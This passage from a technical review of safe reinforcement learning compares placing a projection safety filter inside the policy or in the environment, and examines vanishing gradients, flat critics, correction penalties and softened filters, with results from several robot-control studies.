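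They also measured the effect in a simulated bike-sharing system that distributes 150 bikes among five stations with room for 35 each. The algorithm was DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, with OptLayer as the last layer of the policy. The gradient with respect to the executed action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the raw action was close to zero for most of training, and the policy hardly improved. Only the projection separates the two actions, so it must have removed the signal. This happens easily because the fixed total removes one of the five directions in which the executed action can change, and every full or empty station removes another, so four full stations leave no gradient.

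For flat boundaries, the size of the violation makes no difference to the derivative. For curved ones it does. Gros and colleagues give the general formula

$$\frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial v} = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top$$

where the columns of $N$ are the directions along the boundary at the executed action. The matrix $H$ is the identity for flat constraints and gains an extra term for curved ones, which grows with the size of the correction. Suppose a rule limits the robot's speed to 1 m/s in every direction, so that the permitted velocities form a disc. If the network proposes 4 m/s, the component pointing out of the disc disappears as before, and the component along its edge arrives at only a quarter of its strength. A policy that proposes velocities far outside a curved set therefore learns slowly even in the directions that survive.

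The loss becomes harder to trace with several robots. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train robots that carry a load together under one joint CBF-QP, and point out that one robot's proposal can change the corrections applied to the others. Suppose two robots face each other and a joint filter limits their closing speed to 1 m/s. If robot A proposes to advance at 2 m/s and robot B proposes to stand still, the closest safe pair of speeds has A advancing at 1.5 m/s and B backing away at 0.5 m/s.

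If the critic's gradient is (−1, 0), only A should slow down. The exact filter's derivative changes this to (−0.5, 0.5), which slows A half as much and speeds B up by the same amount, so the proposed closing speed stays at 2 m/s. The derivative has removed the component that would lower that speed. Li, Zhang and colleagues keep a weakened version of this component by training through a softened filter, while an exact filter still determines what the robots execute.

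### The flat critic

With the filter in the environment, the update doesn't contain the filter's derivative, but action aliasing reappears in the critic, which scores raw actions.

All raw velocities $(x, 1)$ with $x$ of at least 0.5 produce the same movement, reward and next state, so their true values are equal. A critic that has learned these values correctly is flat in the rightward direction beyond the limit. Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic. In a corner between two walls, the correct critic is flat in both directions.

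The two problems are in fact the same. For policies with the same weights, the value of a raw action with the filter in the environment equals the value of the corresponding executed action with the filter in the policy:

$$q_{\text{env}}(s,v) = q_{\text{pol}}\big(s,\Phi(s,v)\big)$$

Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_v\, q_{\text{env}}(s,v) = \nabla_v \Phi(s,v)\,\nabla_{\tilde v}\, q_{\text{pol}}(s,\tilde v)$$

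The right-hand side is the gradient that reaches the raw action when the filter is in the policy. In the wall example, both sides equal (0, 0.3). An optimisation layer computes the filter's effect exactly, while a critic must learn it from data. With perfect critics, the policy would receive the same gradient under either placement, so any difference between the placements must come from errors in the critics.

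Such errors can be useful. The true value has a sharp bend at the limit, which a neural network tends to round off. Suppose the value falls by 1 for every additional m/s up to the limit of 0.5 m/s and stays constant beyond it, and the critic averages this curve over 0.2 m/s on either side. For a proposal of 0.6 m/s, the true slope is zero but the critic's slope is −0.25, which is enough to pull the proposal back towards the limit. Below the limit, the critic's slope gets steeper. At 2 m/s the critic's slope is also zero, so this kind of error helps only near the limit. Further out, only larger and less predictable errors could move the proposal.

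A critic that smooths its estimate across the safety limit extends the slope from inside the safe set to the outside, whichever way that slope points. If a faster approach earns more reward, the critic's slope at 0.6 m/s is positive and pushes the proposal further beyond the limit. This inaccuracy can help the policy find a better action, but it does not inherently favor safe ones.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both problems with a simulated quadrotor. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random actions and then adjusted a single action by 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the action stayed outside the safe set, and its projection onto the set missed the optimum. With the filter in the policy, the action didn't improve in the direction perpendicular to the set's boundary.

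In the same exercise with a robot that has to get past an obstacle, the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. With the filter in the policy, the action got stuck at a corner of the set. With the filter in the environment, training ended at an unsafe raw action whose projection was the best safe action. The second result is a clear case of reliance on the filter, since the executed action can't be improved but the policy's proposal is still unsafe.

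In full training runs with TD3, the filter in the environment clearly outperformed the plain filter in the policy on three of four tasks. Markgraf and colleagues take this as support for their view that a flat critic hinders learning only if it is perfect. Their own quadrotor example suggests otherwise, because its critic was a trained network but was still flat enough to leave the action outside the safe set. The theory shows that critic errors can make the two placements differ, but it doesn't predict whether the errors in a particular task will help.

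Everything so far assumes that each critic is trained on the kind of action at which the policy update evaluates it, but some implementations don't do this. If the training data contain only executed actions, they include no unsafe ones. An unmodified algorithm still computes the critic's gradient at the raw action, so the critic has to extrapolate when that action is unsafe. Lin and colleagues attribute slow learning in a smaller bike-sharing problem to this mismatch. In that problem, they could compute the optimal policy and see how slowly the other policies approached it.

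Another shortcut is to evaluate the critic at the executed action but leave out the filter's derivative. Gros and colleagues show that the resulting policy gradient is generally biased. In the wall example, this shortcut can appear to help, because the gradient (−1, 0.3) reaches the policy unchanged and lowers the proposed rightward speed from 2 m/s until it drops below the limit. But if the critic's gradient is (3, 2), every update raises the proposed rightward speed, to 5 and then 10 m/s, while the robot continues to approach the wall at 0.5 m/s.

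Someone reviewing a training program should look for the filter's derivative, and also check which actions the critic was trained on and which action the policy update passes to the critic.

### Stochastic policies

A stochastic policy typically samples its raw action from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's output. After projection, the executed actions have no usable probability density, so the policy gradient uses the log-probability of the raw action instead.

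Gros and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\; A(s,\tilde v)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the executed action is than the policy's average in that state.

The proof first replaces the projection with a slightly softened version that never maps nearby raw actions to the same point. The density of an executed action is then the density of its raw action multiplied by a factor for how much the filter stretches or squeezes the space around it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The stretching factor doesn't depend on the network's weights, so its term has zero gradient and only the gradient of the raw action's log density remains. Finally, the proof takes the limit as the softening goes to zero.

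This argument holds only if the filter doesn't depend on the weights being trained. If the optimiser adjusted $\alpha$ together with the policy, the stretching factor would have its own gradient, which the formula omits.

When the filter is part of the environment, the ordinary policy gradient combines the probability of the raw action with the outcome that followed. Both placements of the filter therefore use the same formula and can differ only in how they estimate the advantage.

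For one class of algorithms even that difference disappears. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a critic $V(s)$ that scores states and not actions. It can estimate the advantage with a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the multipliers of the CBF-QP. Each $\delta_t$ compares what happened in one step with what the critic predicted. The formula contains only rewards and states, so it gives the same result whether the program treats 2 m/s or 0.5 m/s as the action.

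Suppose two A2C runs start with the same weights, settings and random numbers, but one treats the safety filter as part of the policy and the other treats it as part of the environment. Both runs propose the same raw actions, execute the same safe ones and collect the same rewards. Their advantages are therefore equal, which makes their policy and critic updates equal too. Every later step then also starts from equal weights, and Markgraf and colleagues conclude that both runs end with the same policy.

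The lemma holds only if both programs take the log-probability of the raw action. Eisenach, Yang and colleagues note in *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) that using the corrected action instead makes the method off-policy. Suppose the bell curve has a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Most draws exceed the limit, and a program that uses the corrected action records each of these as 0.5 m/s. The update then moves the mean towards 0.5 if the action did better than average and away from 0.5 if it did worse, regardless of what the policy proposed.

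Random draws also make aliasing less severe. Even when the mean is beyond the limit, some draws fall below it, and the robot executes those unchanged. If slower approaches work better, these draws receive more reward, which shifts the mean towards lower speeds. If the value again falls by 1 for every additional m/s and the standard deviation is 1, the gradient with respect to the mean equals minus the share of draws below the limit.

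| Mean proposed speed | Share of draws below 0.5 m/s | Gradient, stochastic policy | Gradient, deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 46% | −0.46 | 0 |
| 2 m/s | 6.7% | −0.067 | 0 |
| 5 m/s | 0.0003% | −0.000003 | 0 |

The gradient weakens with distance but never vanishes. In practice it is useful only within a few standard deviations of the boundary, because at a mean of 5 m/s only about three in a million draws are informative. Policies also tend to become less random as they train. With a standard deviation of 0.3, only about three in ten million draws are informative at a mean of 2 m/s.

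Knowing the filter can still reduce the noise in these updates. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, studied the simplest projection, which clips each action component at a fixed bound. With a mean of 2 m/s, draws of 1, 2 and 3 m/s all lead to the same executed speed, but the ordinary estimator updates the mean differently for each, which only adds noise. If the outcome was good, a draw of 1 lowers the mean, a draw of 3 raises it by the same amount, and a draw of 2 leaves it unchanged.

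Fujita and Maeda replace the density of each draw beyond the bound with the total probability of exceeding the bound. Every such draw then has the same effect on the policy's mean, the average of the original effects. They prove that the new estimator has the same expected value as the original and, for ordinary Gaussian policies, lower variance.

Eisenach and colleagues extend the idea to any fixed transformation of the action, provided the distribution of the transformed actions is tractable. For a general safety filter, whose boundaries change with the state, that distribution rarely has a usable formula. Reducing noise in the gradient estimate can speed up learning, but it doesn't change the average update. The policy therefore becomes no more likely to propose safe actions than it would with the noisier estimate.

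Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO and SAC, two of the most widely used algorithms, out of their formal analysis. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. Its standard form uses the same kind of advantage as A2C, so the step-by-step argument seems to carry over as long as both versions compute the probabilities of raw actions.

SAC (soft actor-critic) differentiates a critic with respect to the action, so both the zero gradient and the flat critic can affect it even though its policy is stochastic. Its objective also includes a bonus for randomness. If the program computes this bonus from the raw distribution, the policy can increase it by spreading proposals further beyond the limit. This doesn't reduce the reward, because the filter maps all of those proposals to the boundary.

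### Why neither objective favours a safe proposal

The gradient is missing because the expected return depends only on what the robot executes. Replacing a proposal of (2, 1) with (0.5, 1) changes neither the movement nor the reward, so the true gradient between them is zero. A more accurate critic, an exact derivative or a less noisy estimator only gives a better estimate of that zero. Without an extra term in the objective, neither placement trains the policy to prefer a safe raw action to an unsafe one that the filter projects onto it.

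For stochastic policies, the objective can even favour unsafe proposals. Suppose the robot earns reward in proportion to its rightward speed, and its proposals have a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If their mean is exactly at the limit of 0.5 m/s, half the draws fall below it, and the average executed speed is only 0.10 m/s. If the mean is 2 m/s, the filter reduces most draws to exactly 0.5 m/s, and the average rises to 0.47 m/s. Proposing speeds far above the limit therefore raises the reward, because the filter then removes most of the randomness from the executed speed. This incentive shrinks if the policy becomes less random, but by then the mean may be far beyond the limit, where the gradient is almost zero and does little to move it back. Fujita and Maeda mention penalising large actions as one way to stop a policy from drifting too far out of bounds.

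Projection alone can leave most of a policy's proposed actions outside the permitted set. Lin and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, under a limit on the total power of its motors. They used PPO, SAC and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), each with a projection outside the policy. With all three, the policy proposed actions that broke the limit in more than 75% of training steps. The limit represents what the motors can deliver and doesn't protect the runner from falling, so the figure is only weak evidence about danger.

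Policies can still internalise a constraint without any extra term if the task happens to favour safe proposals. Keeping a pendulum upright often takes only gentle pushes, well inside the safe set, and the policy can earn the full reward only by proposing them itself. But a robot taking the shortest path round an obstacle does best right at the limit of the safe set, where an unsafe proposal earns as much as a safe one. Even in such cases, the policy may propose safe actions because it started out doing so and never left the safe set, or because it carries over what it learned in states where the best action was in the interior. None of this is guaranteed. To make the safe proposal better than the unsafe one, the training objective needs a term that depends on the raw action, such as a correction penalty.

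## Penalising corrections, and the head-to-head experiments

Markgraf and colleagues found that correction penalties raised TD3's return on all four of their tasks when the filter was part of the policy. When the filter was part of the environment, a penalty removed most of the corrections on two of those tasks. The same penalties did harm when their weight didn't suit the task, and the policy with the highest return was often not the one the filter corrected least.

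### The tasks

One task is to keep a pendulum upright, and another is to keep a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. In the navigation task, a point-sized robot looks for the shortest path to a goal on a map with three obstacles, at least one of which always lies in the way. In the energy task, the policy sets the power of a battery and a heat pump in a building for one day. Its reward is higher when the electricity bill is low and the room is close to a target temperature, and the filter keeps the room between 18 and 24 degrees.

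The best safe action is usually well inside the safe action set for the pendulum and the quadrotor, and often on the boundary in navigation. In the energy task, its position depends on whether cost or comfort matters more at that hour.

Markgraf and colleagues trained each variant seven times and evaluated every trained policy on ten random seeds with the filter on. They tuned the learning settings for training without a filter and reused them for both filter placements. They recorded each episode's return and its number of interventions, the steps at which the filter changed the action. All returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

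### Results without a penalty

The table gives the averages for TD3 before any remedy.

| Task | Interventions, filter in the environment | Interventions, filter in the policy | Return, filter in the environment | Return, filter in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 4.1 | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 200 | −49.4 | −66.3 |
| Navigation | 84 | 82 | −34.2 | −51.3 |
| Energy management | 17 | 23 | −16.1 | −26.5 |

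On the quadrotor, 200 interventions appears to be every step of the episode, so both policies relied on the filter almost completely, yet their returns differ by 17. In navigation, the filter intervened about equally often under both placements, and the returns again differ by 17. On these tasks, the policy trained with the filter in the environment earned higher returns while relying on the filter just as much, so its advantage did not come from learning to satisfy the constraint on its own.

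Results also varied widely with the filter in the policy. On the energy task, the standard deviation was 19, compared with 9 for the filter in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor averages to several training runs that never converged, as would be expected if some runs drifted outside the safe set and had no gradient to bring them back.

With A2C both placements gave identical results, as the theory requires. On the pendulum the filter intervened 170 times per episode and the return was −177, far below TD3's −11.5. A projection makes the smallest change that keeps the pendulum within safe limits, so a policy that relies entirely on it never gets the pendulum properly upright. On the quadrotor the filter intervened 200 times and the return was −66. In navigation it intervened 57 times and the return was −19.5, better than any version of TD3 on that task, with or without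 a remedy.

### Three kinds of penalty

The oldest remedy subtracts the penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert v - \tilde v\rVert^2$$

The weight $w$ sets how heavily a correction is penalised. For the robot at the wall, which proposes (2, 1) and executes (0.5, 1), the squared correction is 2.25. With the filter in the environment, nothing else has to change. The critic scores raw actions, so it learns that 2 m/s is penalised more than 0.5 m/s, and the flat region beyond the limit becomes a slope. It matters that the penalty depends on the distance, because a fixed penalty per correction would be the same for 0.6 m/s and 5 m/s and leave the critic flat between them.

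This doesn't work when the filter is in the policy, because the critic then scores executed actions. The filter turns both (2, 1) and (5, 1) into (0.5, 1), so the critic can't distinguish them, even though their penalties at a weight of 1 are 2.25 and 20.25. Even if it could, the filter's derivative would remove the component of the gradient that points back towards the limit.

The penalty therefore has to reach the network by a route that bypasses the filter. *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) moved it from the reward into the policy's own training objective, so that the network gets the gradient directly and doesn't have to wait for a critic to learn the penalty first. Markgraf and colleagues test a version with the squared correction, which they call the per-sample loss. The derivative of the squared distance to a convex set is twice the correction, so the policy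 gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\big(\nabla_v \Phi(s,v)\,\nabla_{\tilde v}\,q(s,\tilde v) - 2w\,(v-\tilde v)\big)\Big]$$

At the wall, the gradient of the squared correction is (3, 0). If the critic's gradient is (−1, 0.3) and $w$ is 1, the filter's derivative reduces the critic's gradient to (0, 0.3). Subtracting the penalty's gradient then gives (−3, 0.3), which moves the proposal back towards the limit.

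The proposal slows down as it approaches the limit, however. At 0.6 m/s the penalty's gradient is only 0.2, and at 0.5 m/s it is zero. If each update moves the proposal by a tenth of the gradient, the excess over the limit falls by a fifth each time, from 1.5 to 1.2 to 0.96, and never reaches zero. The critic assigns a higher value to a speed below 0.5 m/s, but this affects the updates only once the proposal is inside the safe set. In practice optimisers take less regular steps, and an update may carry the proposal across the limit, but the loss itself does not push it past that point.

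The third remedy, which Markgraf and colleagues propose themselves, is a second critic that predicts all future penalties from a raw action:

$$q_{\text{pen}}(s,v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, w\,\lVert v_{t+k}-\tilde v_{t+k}\rVert^2\Big]$$

It learns in the same way as the ordinary critic, from the present penalty plus its own estimate for the next state. The policy gradient then has one part that passes through the filter and one that goes around it:

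$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\big(\nabla_v \Phi(s,v)\,\nabla_{\tilde v}\,q(s,\tilde v) - \nabla_v\, q_{\text{pen}}(s,v)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty critic can push a proposal into the interior because it accounts for later corrections. Suppose the policy proposes 0.4 m/s when the robot is half a metre from the wall. That speed is safe there, so the per-sample loss is zero. But if the policy keeps proposing it, the robot will soon be within 0.4 metres of the wall and the filter will have to slow it. The penalty critic attributes some of the penalty for that later correction to the present speed, so its gradient favours a slower approach. Once the policy slows down by itself and avoids later corrections, the critic predicts no penalty and the effect ends.

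A penalty in the reward also accounts for future corrections, because the ordinary critic adds up future penalties along with future rewards. For A2C, this is the same method as the penalty critic. Markgraf and colleagues also use the per-sample loss with stochastic policies, applying it to the mean of the policy's distribution.

### What the penalties did to the return

Markgraf and colleagues tried the weights 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The next table shows TD3's highest average return for each remedy, with the weight in brackets. They used the penalty in the reward with the filter in the environment, and the other two remedies with the filter in the policy.

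| Task | Penalty in the reward | Per-sample loss | Penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −13.2 (0.1) | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −42.8 (2) | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Navigation | −32.7 (0.5) | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy management | −18.7 (0.1) | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

Both remedies improved the return on all four tasks when the filter was in the policy, and in navigation the per-sample loss cut the shortfall from −51 to −26. The gains were small when the filter was in the environment. On the pendulum and energy tasks, even the best of the four penalty weights gave a lower return than no penalty.

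The per-sample loss did best in navigation, but the penalty critic beat it on the other three tasks. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best action lies. If it is on the boundary of the safe set, the per-sample loss moves the proposed action straight to it, and accounting for later steps, as the penalty critic does, adds nothing. If the best action is inside the set, the per-sample loss still moves the proposal only as far as the boundary, so the policy misses some reward.

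In their statistical tests, one of the two remedies for the filter in the policy always matched or beat the penalised filter in the environment. This comparison slightly favours the filter in the policy, since it sets the better of two methods, each tried with four weights, against one method tried with four. On the quadrotor, the task with the most corrections, the two sides were about equal. All three remedies also did best there at the largest weight tested, so a larger one might have changed the ranking.

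### What the penalties did to the corrections

The comparison changes if the aim is a policy that needs fewer corrections. These are the interventions per episode for the same policies at the same weights.

| Task | Penalty in the reward | Per-sample loss | Penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.03 | 1.3 | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor | 46 | 193 | 135 |
| Navigation | 80 | 44 | 43 |
| Energy management | 3.1 | 15.8 | 11.7 |

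On the quadrotor, the penalty in the reward reduced interventions from 194 to 46, and the penalty critic reduced them from 200 to 135. The per-sample loss raised the return by 17, but the filter still intervened at 193 of 200 steps. The policy may have learned to propose actions just outside the boundary, which the filter still has to change slightly.

The energy task shows the conflict most clearly. A reward penalty removed every intervention but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1 at weight 1 and −20.9 at weight 2. The penalty critic at weight 2 reached a return of −12.6, with 12 interventions a day. Someone who will always run the filter would pick the penalty-critic policy, while someone who may have to do without it has reason to consider a policy trained with the reward penalty.

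In the pendulum task, the penalty critic gave the highest return, but it raised interventions from 4 to between 5 and 17, depending on the weight, when it was designed to reduce them. The counts vary so much between evaluations that a few bad runs may explain the increase. Still, we can't assume that corrections became rarer just because the training code includes a correction penalty.

The count also doesn't reflect how large the corrections are. A hundred corrections of 0.1 m/s add up to a squared penalty of 1, the same as one correction of 1 m/s. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty almost to zero and still trigger the filter at every step. A log of correction sizes is more useful than a count for judging how dangerous the raw actions are. Neither replaces a filter-off test, because both cover only states that the robot reaches with the filter running.

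### When the weight is wrong

In principle, the penalty weight should hardly matter for a deterministic policy that is flexible enough. Such a policy can propose the same actions that the best filtered policy ends up executing, which earns the same reward and incurs no penalty. A penalty of any size therefore leaves the best achievable return unchanged and only favours safe proposals among policies that achieve it. A bad weight does harm by affecting how the policy learns.

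The TD3 pendulum is the plainest case. Without a penalty, the filter in the environment intervened about once in a hundred episodes, so the penalty had almost nothing left to remove. Adding one lowered the return at every weight:

| Weight | TD3 pendulum, return | A2C pendulum, return | A2C navigation, return | A2C navigation, interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −11.5 | −177 | −19.5 | 57 |
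| 0.1 | −13.2 | −33 | −22.0 | 66 |
| 0.5 | −29.3 | −25 | −41.3 | 97 |
| 1 | −23.3 | −114 | −50.2 | 100 |
| 2 | −45.5 | −156 | −56.1 | 100 |

The size of the penalty is a likely reason. The pendulum's control input ranges from −8 to 8. If the penalty uses the same units, a correction from 8 to 4 incurs a penalty of 32 at weight 2, nearly three times what a good policy loses in a whole episode. Early in training, when proposals are still erratic, the critic learns mostly about penalties and very little about keeping the pendulum upright.

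Without a penalty, A2C on the same pendulum had 170 interventions per episode. A small penalty, with weight 0.5, cut that to below one and raised the return from −177 to −25, but at weight 2 most of the gain was gone. So the same penalty on the same task can harm one algorithm and greatly help another, and the number of interventions before adding it was a good indication of which would happen.

In navigation, A2C did worse with every remedy, at every weight, than without one. At weight 1, the filter intervened 100 times per episode in every run, even though training had penalised the policy for every correction. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task and to the strength of plain A2C. One possible explanation for the count is that the robot stalls beside an obstacle and keeps pushing gently against it. This would trigger the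 filter at every step, incur only a tiny penalty for each correction, and keep the robot from reaching the goal.

Randomness adds to the trouble, because the argument that a penalty leaves the best return unchanged fails for a policy that can't control its proposals exactly. At the wall, a policy with a mean of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s exceeds the limit half the time, and its squared correction averages 0.5 per step. It can reduce this to about 0.006 by lowering its mean to −1.5 m/s, driving away from the wall. A policy that has to squeeze past obstacles to reach its goal can't keep that far away. It can also reduce its corrections by becoming less random, but it has to learn this before it learns from the penalty to keep away.

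The same thing happened years earlier with ordinary collision penalties. Pham and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm, without a filter, to reach a target next to an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm went for the target and never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the target. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions. A filter keeps the robot safe at any penalty weight, but someone still has to search for a good one.

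The comparison also depends on how the runs are averaged. In their main figures, Markgraf and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. If one run in seven fails, it is left out. That may be why they write that penalties usually beat the per-sample loss with A2C, while the plain averages for the pendulum show the opposite, −25 for the penalty against about −7 for the per-sample loss. The −25 has a standard deviation of 41, which suggests a few very bad results among many good ones. The interquartile mean is a fair summary for someone who can train several policies and keep the best, but it is too optimistic for someone who can train only one.

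The published A2C figures for the energy task don't support any conclusion, because the per-sample loss column repeats the TD3 figures exactly, and the reward penalty and penalty critic columns differ although the two methods should give the same results.

### Earlier comparisons

Pham and colleagues ran the first comparison of this kind, on a simulated six-joint industrial arm that had to reach a target without hitting anything. They trained it with TRPO and counted the episodes until the average reward reached 700. This took 5,350 episodes without the filter, and 4,950 with the filter in the environment and updates on the raw actions. With updates on the executed actions alone, the average reward had still not reached 700 after 7,000 episodes. The fastest scheme took 3,250 episodes and updated the network twice, first on the raw actions with a penalty for breaking the constraints, and then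 on the executed actions with their full reward.

None of the four schemes passed gradients through the filter, so the experiment is not evidence against doing so, though people sometimes cite it as such. The failure occurred when a stochastic policy learned from actions it had not proposed, and Pham and colleagues attribute it to the distance between the executed and raw actions. The success of the double update doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because that scheme changed two things at once. The experiment does show that a filter need not slow learning. The winning scheme reached the target reward in 5 hours 48 minutes, about two hours less than training without a filter, even though the filter added 4 milliseconds to every step.

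Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. They tested 13 algorithms, with ten seeds each, on a simulated two-joint arm and three simulated running or hopping robots, under various limits on torque and power. Their penalty is proportional to the size of the violation, not its square. At the wall, its gradient would therefore be as large for a proposal of 0.6 m/s as for one of 5 m/s, and it wouldn't shrink near the limit.

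In their data, the fairest test of the two placements is a set of TD3 runs with small batches of 16 samples.

| Robot | Filter in the environment | With penalty | Filter in the policy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,826 | 6,787 | 7,053 | 7,306 |
| Hopper | 3,193 | 3,247 | 3,154 | 3,290 |
| Walker2d | 3,409 | 3,767 | 2,837 | 3,292 |

The penalty helped in all six pairs, though some of the differences are within the noise. Neither placement won overall. But Kasaura and colleagues used such small batches only because the optimisation layer was too slow for the normal ones. With normal batches, the penalised filter in the environment reached 8,475 on HalfCheetah and 4,898 on Walker2d, well above anything in the table. So for a fixed amount of computing time, the layer's slowness lowers the reward.

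Kasaura and colleagues also measured the harm done when the critic learns from executed actions but the policy update evaluates it at raw ones. On the arm with a limit on combined torque, the average reward was −4.7 with this mismatch and 17.8 when the critic learned from raw actions. Adding a penalty closed about two thirds of the gap. For a first attempt, they recommend SAC with the filter in the environment, with or without a penalty. This method is easy to implement and was among the best three under most conditions. They report rewards but not corrections, so we can't tell from their results which policies had learned to stay within the limits without correction.

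Krasowski and colleagues kept the filter's placement fixed and varied its type. On a pendulum and a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms, they compared projection with action masks and with filters that replace an unsafe action with an unrelated safe one. Replacement did best on average, and a penalty for triggering the filter improved training further. Replacement's advantage is hard to explain by action aliasing alone, because if the substitute is a random safe action, all unsafe proposals in a state have the same expected return, which is more aliasing than projection causes. A plausible explanation is that random substitutes come from all over the safe set, so the critic is trained on good actions in the interior, whereas projection moves unsafe actions only to the boundary.

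These three studies favoured the filter in the environment with a penalty, mostly because it was simple and fast. The later results narrow that conclusion. For TD3, on tasks where the penalised filter in the environment performed poorly, a filter in the policy with a suitable loss earned more reward.

### Softening the filter

All these penalties leave the filter as it is and add a term to the objective. One can also soften the filter so that its derivative no longer deletes any direction. The relaxed CBF-QP does this by allowing a violation at a price. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) lets that price depend on uncertainty. Its constraint comes from a learned safety critic, an ensemble of networks whose disagreement $\sigma$ shows how unsure they are, and the filter tolerates larger violations where $\sigma$ is large.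 With a single constraint $a\cdot u \ge b$, solving the program gives

$$\tilde v = v + a\,\frac{b - a\cdot v}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\rho}$$

whenever the raw action breaks the constraint, where $\rho$ is the weight on the violation. Suppose $\rho$ is 1. At the wall, a $\sigma$ of 1 lets half the critic's gradient towards or away from the wall through, but the robot then approaches at 1.25 m/s, two and a half times the limit.

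For a single constraint, the filter always removes the same share of the gradient as of the excess speed. A filter that removes 99% of the excess also removes 99% of the gradient, and one that passes half the gradient leaves half the excess. Softening the filter can't avoid this trade-off as long as the same filter controls the robot. The solution is to execute the exact filter and use the soft one only for computing gradients, as Li, Zhang and colleagues do for their teams of robots.

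*FAITH* changes the softness over time. Its filter is a network that at first passes actions through almost unchanged. Training gradually raises the weight on safety relative to the weight on staying close to the proposed action, until the network approximates a projection. The network also returns an action when no action meets its learned condition, whereas an exact program has no solution in that case.

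A different approach mixes the raw action with that of a cautious controller. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, execute

$$\tilde v = (1-\beta(s))\,v + \beta(s)\,v_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\beta$ rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the edge of the safe region. The derivative is $1-\beta$ times the identity matrix, so the gradient gets weaker but keeps its direction. Suppose the cautious controller at the wall simply stops. Bringing 2 m/s down to 0.5 m/s requires a $\beta$ of 0.75. The critic's gradient of (−1, 0.3) then reaches the network as (−0.25, 0.075), with the signal to slow down intact. But the robot's speed along the wall also drops, from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s, whereas a projection would have left it alone.

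Because $\beta$ depends only on the state, the mixture can't guarantee that a particular action is safe. Cao and colleagues therefore set $\beta$ to 1 when a monitor detects an imminent violation. No gradient then passes in any direction, so the design depends on partial mixing acting early enough to make these overrides rare.

In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the policy's target position was up to 0.2 metres from the cautious controller's. With a hard switch between policy and controller, interventions became rarer at first, but for targets that conflicted with the controller, the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps while the critic's error rose sharply. With the mixture, the average $\beta$ kept falling. On a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor, the mixture earned a return of 741 with no violations, while the hard switch earned 17.5 with 50 violations.

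A falling $\beta$ can overstate internalisation, because the optimiser also trains how sharply $\beta$ rises near the edge. In the conflicting tasks, training delayed the mixing, so part of the decline comes from a looser filter rather than safer proposals. Cao and colleagues also compare their method with a CBF projection, but that baseline broke the safety limits thousands of times on a four-legged robot. A projection that enforced those limits would not have done so, so the comparison provides little evidence about exact filters.

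Kasaura and colleagues tested two mappings that avoid the solver. Alpha-projection moves an unsafe action straight towards the centre of the safe set until it enters the set. In a corner between two walls, where ordinary projection removes the whole gradient, alpha-projection removes only the component towards the centre. Radial squashing compresses all actions towards the centre with a smooth curve whose derivative is never exactly zero but can come very close. If the safe speeds run from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, a proposal of 2 m/s keeps only about 0.1% of its gradient. Radial squashing also changes safe actions, turning 0.5 m/s into 0.38 m/s, so it isn't strictly a safety filter.

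With TD3, both mappings performed about as well as the optimisation layer and ran much faster. With SAC, radial squashing had an average reward of −2.3 on one of the arm tasks, where most other methods reached about 18. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain the failure.

Without a reliable model of the system, the filter can consist of a few gradient steps on a learned estimate of danger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, combine such a filter with a penalty. They train a critic to predict future safety costs and penalise the policy whenever the predicted cost of its raw action exceeds a threshold. When the policy acts, up to 20 small gradient steps adjust the action until the predicted cost is below the threshold. Unrolling these steps as layers of a network makes the filter differentiable, but the training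 loss is computed on the raw action.

They also removed each half in turn. The task used a four-legged robot that gets more reward for running faster but has to stay within a speed limit.

| Version | Share of steps over the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95% | 1,382 |
| Gradient steps only | 39% | 989 |
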